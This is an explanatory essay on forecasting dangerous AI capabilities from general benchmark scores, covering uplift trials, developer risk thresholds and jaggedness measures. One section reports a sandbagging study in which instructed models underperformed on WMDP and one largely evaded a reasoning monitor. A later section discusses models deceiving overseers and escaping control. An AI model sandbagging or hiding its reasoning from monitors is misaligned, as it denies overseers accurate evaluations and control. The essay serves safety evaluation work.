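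The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with access to the models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not significant, but there were too few successes to rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

Partial progress suggests some benefit from the models. In the task of growing cells, 68.8% of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with the models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after seeing the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62,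 which includes no effect.

The models helped less in the laboratory than their benchmark scores suggested, for several reasons. They often gave wrong genetic sequences or reagents for one of the tasks, and novices would have had trouble noticing the errors. Some of the work also required manual skill that people can't learn from text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with access to the models came to find them less helpful.

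Hong and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are a poor guide to practical usefulness. Their conclusion is about how much a model helps, not whether that help increases with general ability. A model could score above experts on written questions and give novices only a little help, even if each more capable successor gave slightly more. To measure the correlation, researchers would need to repeat the trial with several models of different general ability. The models in this trial are also more than a year old, so its result does not show the limit of what current ones can do.

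Scores on written tests of laboratory skill can also diverge, even for one model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with experts on tests of practical knowledge. For the first two tests below, the expert score is an estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, and for the third it is the score of the experts' most common answers.

| Test | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct | Expert mark |
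|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Knowledge that usually comes from experience | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |

Astra scored almost twice the expert mark in virology but below the expert mark on published protocols. Different people set the expert marks, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable. Even so, an evaluator could not tell from a general score which of these tests Astra would fall short on.

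### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. On the third test in the table, Astra's two scores differ by the equivalent of 16 of the 60 questions. If Astra had answered those 16 as accurately as the other 44, it would have scored about 86%. That is still above the expert mark, but its plain score of 63.3% is below it.

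If stronger models refuse more often, counting refusals as errors can hide a correlation between hazardous knowledge and general ability, while counting them as correct can create one even if hazardous knowledge stays the same. OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in Astra's reported biology scores to its safety training, not to greater capability. Testing a version without safety training avoids the problem, and Anthropic did this when it measured how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a simulated covert influence campaign.

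A model could also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to sandbag on WMDP, accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second model monitored their reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol almost every time but Astra in less than 11% of cases.

These models were following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that Astra sandbags on its own. It does show that a dangerous capability score far below what the general score suggests has become harder to interpret, because the model may either lack the skill or be hiding it.

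### Which thresholds current models have reached

Large developers compare test results with thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

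Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, defines two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Claude Opus 5.5 has CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

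The last column of the table covers a model's ability to speed up AI research. A dash means that the table gives no finding for that cell, not that the model fell below a threshold.

| Model | Cyber | Biology and chemistry | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | High, not Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High, not Critical | High | Below High |
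| Claude Opus 5.5 | At or above Mythos 5.1 on all reported tests | CB-1, not CB-2 | Far from replacing researchers |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | At or above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's tests | CB-1, not CB-2 | Well below human researchers |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Carbon | – | – | – |

The cyber entries for Claude are comparisons with earlier models, not threshold levels. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies the company's own "critical capability levels" to weapons and cyber. Argon is an October model that Neon has since replaced. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on the report, notes that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds.

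### Why the thresholds are not on one scale

In biology, OpenAI's and Anthropic's levels roughly match. OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern help with known threats, and Critical and CB-2 both concern new ones. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 therefore received similar ratings. The definitions still differ in ways that could matter for a borderline model. For example, OpenAI's Critical level also covers a model that completes the whole engineering process without human help, while Anthropic's definition depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts.

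The companies also have to decide how much doubt to tolerate. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology because the model passed the mark on three of four tests, but says further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a model it was developing, which is a weaker finding than showing that the model has them. Anthropic wrote that it held its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Two companies with the same evidence could assign different levels if one required more proof.

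A company can also change its own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for automating AI research. Findings from before and after the change may mean different things, even if they have the same label.

### Specialised models or unequal bars

OpenAI's risk ratings for cyber went from behind those for biology to ahead of them in little more than a year, which at first looks like evidence of specialisation. In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High for biological risk, and in December it was still preparing for the first model that would reach High in cyber. It then rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in both. By September 2026, Astra had reached Critical in cyber, while biology remained at High.

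A single general ability could produce this sequence. Suppose one score determines everything a model can do, and OpenAI's thresholds lie at these invented points on that score's scale.

| Bar | Score needed |
|---|---|
| High in biology | 140 |
| High in cyber | 152 |
| Critical in cyber | 166 |
| Critical in biology | 180 |

A model that scores 145 is High in biology only. One that scores 160 is High in both biology and cyber, and one that scores 167 is Critical in cyber and High in biology. These are the same three findings in the same order, even though the skills in this example are perfectly correlated. OpenAI chose its levels by the harm a model could do, and there is no reason for harm in two domains to become possible at the same level of general ability.

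Two models that crossed the same thresholds in opposite orders would be stronger evidence of specialisation. For example, one might be Critical in cyber but not in biology, and the other the reverse. A single ability with fixed thresholds couldn't produce that pattern. None of the findings in the table show it, and comparing an OpenAI model with an Anthropic one can't show it either, because the two companies use different thresholds.

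Comparing two models from one company on the same tests is more informative. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test that Anthropic reported and on many general evaluations. In biology the two differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. A version of Opus 5.5 with less safety training was also slightly worse at running a simulated influence campaign. Together with Sonnet 5's weak cyber results, this suggests that dangerous skills can vary somewhat independently among leading models. However, the differences reported for Opus 5.5 are mostly small, while the cyber gap between Sonnet 5 and the Opus models was large enough for Anthropic to mention it at release.

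## Forecasting: predicting which dangerous capabilities a model will have

Forecasters who use a general score to predict a dangerous skill care more about whether the skill will exceed some danger threshold than about its average level. A weaker correlation makes predictions about the threshold much less reliable.

### What a weaker correlation does to a forecast

Rescale the general score z and the dangerous skill x so that both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all models, and let r be their correlation. If both are normally distributed, a model with general score z has an expected skill of rz, with a scatter of √(1 − r²) around that value. Put the danger threshold at x = 2, which 2.3% of models exceed whatever the correlation. The chance that a particular model exceeds it is

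P = 1 − Φ( (2 − rz) / √(1 − r²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| General score | Chance of exceeding the threshold, r = 0.9 | Chance, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| z = 1 (above 84% of models) | 0.6% | 4% |
| z = 2.5 (above 99% of models) | 72% | 19% |

At the weaker correlation, the modest model is about seven times as likely to be dangerous as it is at the stronger correlation, and an alarm about the strong model would usually be false.

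By the same formula, a regulator who tests only models with a general score above 2 would test 59% of the dangerous models at r = 0.9, but only 18% at r = 0.5. To catch 95% of the dangerous models, the regulator would have to test the top 10% of models by general score at r = 0.9 and the top 60% at r = 0.5.

These figures are based on the assumptions that the scatter is the same at every level, that the scores reflect the models' full ability, and that the new model comes from the same population as the models used to estimate r. The last assumption is doubtful whenever developers change how they train models. Normal curves also have thin tails, so if a few developers train models specifically for one dangerous skill, the table will understate how often surprises occur. However, a correlation that is low only because of range restriction does not make forecasts worse.

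### Forecasts from a single number

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) measured how well a single number predicts benchmark scores. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups and predicted each later group's scores using S-shaped curves fitted to all the groups before it. The six target benchmarks covered areas such as mathematics, science and following instructions. The predictors included the first principal component of the models' other benchmark scores and their Elo rating from Arena users.

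The last column of the table shows what these errors would mean for a threshold if they were normally distributed.

| Known about the new model | Root-mean-square error, in points | Chance of crossing a threshold 10 points above the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 6.8 | 7% |
| Elo rating | 8.0 | 11% |
| Pre-training compute | 10.2 | 16% |
| Release date | 14.6 | 25% |

A forecaster predicting models that don't exist yet can use only a date as input. For the best models of each period, Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated the first component to a future date and predicted each benchmark from it, with an error of 8.2 points. Predicting each benchmark directly from the date gave an error of 12.5 points. These two figures are less certain than those in the table because few models were at the frontier.

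They then used the Elo version of this method to forecast Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. In February 2025 they expected scores of 55% by January 2026 for models with simple tools, and 66% with better supporting software. Their best guess for a score of 90% was December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from April 2026 to April 2029. They warned that the forecasts might be too conservative because nearly all their data predated reasoning models.

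More recent data give similar errors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them with a median error of about 4.6 points. The table's root-mean-square error of 6.8 would correspond to about the same median if the errors were normally distributed, although the two studies used different models and tests. For newly released models, the median error was 9.2 points when one score was known, almost twice the error when five were known.

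Reasoning models were also easier to predict than non-reasoning ones, which is some evidence against the idea that RL has already made capability profiles erratic. But stronger models were easier to predict too, and most reasoning models are strong, so reasoning may not be the cause.

Median error is a poor guide to how well the method predicts models with unusual profiles, which matter most for safety. The method became less accurate when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed a model's closest peers from the data, and they say it can't reliably predict results for a model that has no close neighbour. A new kind of specialist would have none. They therefore trained a second system to estimate which predictions are reliable. Among the 20% of predictions it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.8 points. An evaluator could use such a system to decide which tests to skip, and run the ones where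 the estimated risk of error is high.

Some specialised tests are harder to predict than others. For *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, most of them agentic, with two sets of supporting software per model. One shared factor explained most of the variation in scores. They picked 12 of the benchmarks, and each of the others had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of those 12. But FinanceAgent, which tests financial research, and LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biology research, were hard to predict.

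That result is a reason not to infer biology skills from a general score, but it may partly reflect how the models behaved as well as what they knew. Shi and colleagues observed that GPT-5.4 tended to give up on hard LAB-Bench tasks, while Gemini often started with a correct hypothesis and abandoned it after finding conflicting information online. With only eight models, such behaviour could lower the correlation even if the models' biology knowledge closely tracked their general ability.

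### Profiles with several axes

If one number misses specialists, the obvious remedy is to use more. A four-axis Bayesian version of the ECI, fitted to data up to August 2026, gives each model m four abilities θ_m1 to θ_m4. The expected score on benchmark b is, in essence,

s = g_b + (1 − g_b) · σ( Σₖ a_bk θ_mk − d_b ),

where σ is the S-shaped curve, d_b is the benchmark's difficulty and g_b is the score from guessing, such as 25% with four options. The loading a_bk states how much the benchmark depends on ability k. Because the abilities are added together, a model can make up for weakness in one with strength in another. "Bayesian" means that the method starts from stated assumptions and returns a range of plausible values for each ability, not a single estimate.

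The labels for the axes come from the benchmarks that depend most purely on each one.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP chemistry and biology, GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-bench Pro, the Remote Labor Index and other long tasks |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests that models had nearly saturated by 2024 |

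Only 6% of the table of scores is filled, and the average test-taker has about six results. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the software produced different axes. Its developers therefore included human groups as test-takers and required, for example, that experts be at least as good as generalists on every axis. They also assumed that each model in a family is probably better than the one before, unless the data show otherwise. All ten runs then agreed on the axes, though four placed the human groups and 18 older or small models differently.

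The four-axis version predicted held-out scores better than a single index did, by about 1,000 ± 33 units of log-likelihood. But the comparison included people, who find abstract puzzles easy and graduate science hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can fit both, so much of the improvement may come from describing people better, and the result doesn't prove that models need four axes. The published test also held out scattered results rather than whole new models, so it doesn't measure how well the four axes would forecast the next release.

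The second axis is the most informative about dangerous capabilities. Hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry lies on the same axis as graduate science, which agrees with the high correlations Ren and colleagues found. Frontier models score above every human group on this axis, but the index's developers attribute that mostly to breadth of recall. On WMDP chemistry, for example, experts average 43% and the best model scores 81%, because few chemists know the whole field. None of the axes represents persuasion, negotiation or laboratory skill, and adding axes can't capture skills nobody has measured.

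### Training data and tests in each domain

A forecaster who knew what a developer had trained a model on could predict the model's strengths and weaknesses before seeing its benchmark scores. The pre-training experiments showed that more code raises coding scores at the expense of factual knowledge, and RL on bargaining made a fairly small model better than GPT-5.4 at haggling. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite research suggesting that their second factor may partly reflect how much a model practised the kind of task a benchmark tests.

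If skills grow mainly with relevant training data, they should improve fastest where developers can easily generate practice tasks. A program can build a simulated network and check whether an attack succeeded, but experiments with living cells are slow and expensive, and measuring persuasion requires human listeners. Cyber skill would then rise before practical laboratory skill. Recent results suggest that it does, though the cyber gains could also come from better programming skill.

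Developers rarely disclose their training mixtures or RL environments, so outsiders can't check how accurate such forecasts would be. A list of environments could still help a regulator decide what to test. For example, if a developer bought hundreds of simulated company networks, the regulator would have reason to test the model for hacking even if its general score were ordinary.

The most direct approach is to test each dangerous skill, but every test is noisy, so the general score is still useful. Suppose a model with a general score of z = 1 scores 2.3 on a test of a dangerous skill, and the test has a standard error of 0.4. Combining the test result with the forecast from the general score, weighted by their precision, gives a 12% chance that the true skill exceeds 2 if the correlation r is 0.9, and a 48% chance if r is 0.5. The evaluator therefore has more reason to suspect a lucky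 result, and to give the test less weight, when the correlation is strong.

Results also depend on the software around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools Pimpale and colleagues used, while the best public system using that model reached 62.2%. Effects this large may be unusual, since Shi and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered about five times as much as the choice of software. But someone planning an attack would look for the best software, so a test with simple tools can miss a dangerous capability.

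Broad testing is expensive. The evaluation by Shi and colleagues used more than $300,000 of computing. When they reviewed the hardest remaining tasks by hand, they rejected about a third as broken, some because the tests required exact wording that wasn't in the instructions. A low score on a hard test can reflect faulty tasks instead of a missing skill.

Developers can test earlier by using checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. Comparing checkpoints from just before and after an RL stage would isolate that stage's effect, and a checkpoint from before safety training would refuse less. But even if tests find no dangerous skill in a checkpoint, the finished model may have one, because later training can add it.

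### Measuring how uneven a model is

Morris and colleagues propose using tests across domains to build a standard profile of a model. All nine authors work at Google DeepMind, but they present the proposal as their own opinion, not company policy. One of them, Ryan Burnell, led the early study that found three factors in language model scores.

They first choose a list of tasks, which could be based on cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the work people actually use models for. For each task i, they compute how far the model is from a human average, in human standard deviations, and cap the result at a limit C:

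z′ᵢ = max( −C, min( C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ ) ).

The set of these values is the jaggedness profile. Its standard deviation is the jaggedness index,

J = √( (1/N) Σᵢ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ),

and the change in J from one model to the next is the trend. A model that is two standard deviations above people at everything has a J of 0, as does one that is equally far below them at everything.

The profile is much more useful than the index for forecasting danger. Suppose a model scores 2 on two tasks and −1 on two others. J is 1.5 whether its strengths are virology and hacking or trivia and chess. The cap, which makes the index less sensitive to extreme scores, also hides differences among the extreme scores that safety evaluators look for. At C = 3, a model that improves from 3 to 6 standard deviations above people at finding software flaws gets the same score, so neither the profile nor the index changes.

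Morris and colleagues want developers to compute these measures during training as well as at release, to see how particular data and methods affect a model's profile. They suggest large changes in J could be an early warning. The paper gives only the two-task Gemini example and leaves estimates for real models to future work, so nobody yet knows how much warning J would give.

### Whether a specialist is safer

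A complex attack rarely depends on one skill, so a model that is brilliant at engineering but poor at understanding people may be less able to seize power. It might fail to deceive its overseers, recruit accomplices or adjust a plan when someone reacts unexpectedly. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that a very uneven model may need people to fill the gaps in its abilities, which gives them a chance to notice and stop it.

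Proposals for AI confined to science and engineering try to achieve this on purpose. Developers would train a system on technical material, keep it away from information about people, and use it only for technical problems. Richard Ngo gave a reason for optimism in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether AI would do great science before it could take over the world. Ngo argued that evolution has optimised human brains very little for science, whereas gaining power draws on things humans did evolve to do. An AI as good as Einstein at science may therefore be much easier to build than one equally good at gaining power.

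Critics reply that the two tasks need the same skills. A scientist has to form hypotheses, plan a long series of steps, notice problems and work around them. They argue that a system that can do this for an unsolved problem in physics could also apply these skills to people, because the change of subject makes little difference. They add that scientific results can be dangerous in themselves, since a system that never speaks to anyone could still design a weapon for its users.

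The transfer experiments don't clearly favour either side. RL on mathematics often improved performance on logic puzzles and science questions, but it had little effect on conversation in a model that could already follow instructions. This suggests that technical training doesn't automatically produce social skill. But the experiments trained small models briefly on short problems, while the critics' argument is about systems that carry out original research.

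Current language models also don't meet the proposal's main condition. Their pre-training data includes novels, arguments, and accounts of fraud and war, and they already persuade people better than expert humans do in text conversations. RL on code may not improve these skills, but it doesn't remove them. A developer who wanted a system ignorant of people would have to change pre-training, which would remove much of the general knowledge that makes current models useful.

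Specialist models pose a different risk because they can be dangerous in one domain while their general scores look ordinary. Suppose there are five dangerous skills, each with a threshold of 2 and independent scatter. A model at z = 1 has about a 3% chance of exceeding at least one threshold if r = 0.9, but 19% if r = 0.5. Morris and colleagues note that a system with superhuman ability in one field and little common sense could cause accidents by pursuing a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences. They also note that several specialist strengths in coding and research could speed up AI development even if the model remained weak elsewhere.

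Both arguments can be right because they concern different dangers. Uneven abilities may reduce the risk that a model escapes control by itself, but they may do little to stop a person from misusing the one skill it has, because the person can supply the others. For example, a criminal could use the model for hacking and handle the negotiations without it.

### Triggers based on compute or a general score

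A compute trigger requires extra tests or safeguards for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Its great advantage is that the developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before starting it. A model also can't lower the figure by refusing or underperforming. But compute predicted benchmark scores less accurately than general ability did, with errors of 10.2 points compared with 6.8, and Pimpale and colleagues counted only pre-training compute.

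A regulatory threshold based on training compute would catch most dangerous models if skills rise together, because large runs would improve every skill. But if RL produces specialized models, a developer could use a little extra compute to add a dangerous skill to a modest model and stay below the threshold. Counting RL compute would help with long RL runs but not with short ones. A regulator worried about specialized models would therefore need a second criterion based on what the training covered.

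A trigger based on a general capability score is more accurate and reflects better training methods, but the score can't be measured until there is a model to test. The score also has no natural unit. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark results can usually show which model is more capable but not by how much. In the ECI, the size of a gap between two models depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose and on the available benchmarks, which designers build to distinguish between the models that exist at the time. Epoch AI first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and later at 150, only because it changed the scale.

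A rule that requires new tests after every five-point gain relies on five points representing the same improvement at 130 as at 160. A rule to test every model that scores at least as high as a chosen earlier model depends only on how models rank, so rescaling the scores would not affect it. However, it would still miss a specialist model that ranks lower.

The arguments about specialists lead to different testing rules depending on the main fear. If the main fear is a model that acts by itself, the worrying model has a high general score and few weaknesses, so a threshold on that score is a reasonable first filter. Morris and colleagues support this use by suggesting that dangerous strengths are more likely to emerge as the floor of general ability rises. If the main fear is misuse, a low general score shouldn't exempt a model from cyber or biology tests, especially when its developer trained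 it for related work. To cover both cases, evaluators could run cheap screening tests on every capable model and reserve expensive trials for those that score high on either the general measure or a screening test. This would cost less than testing every model in full.
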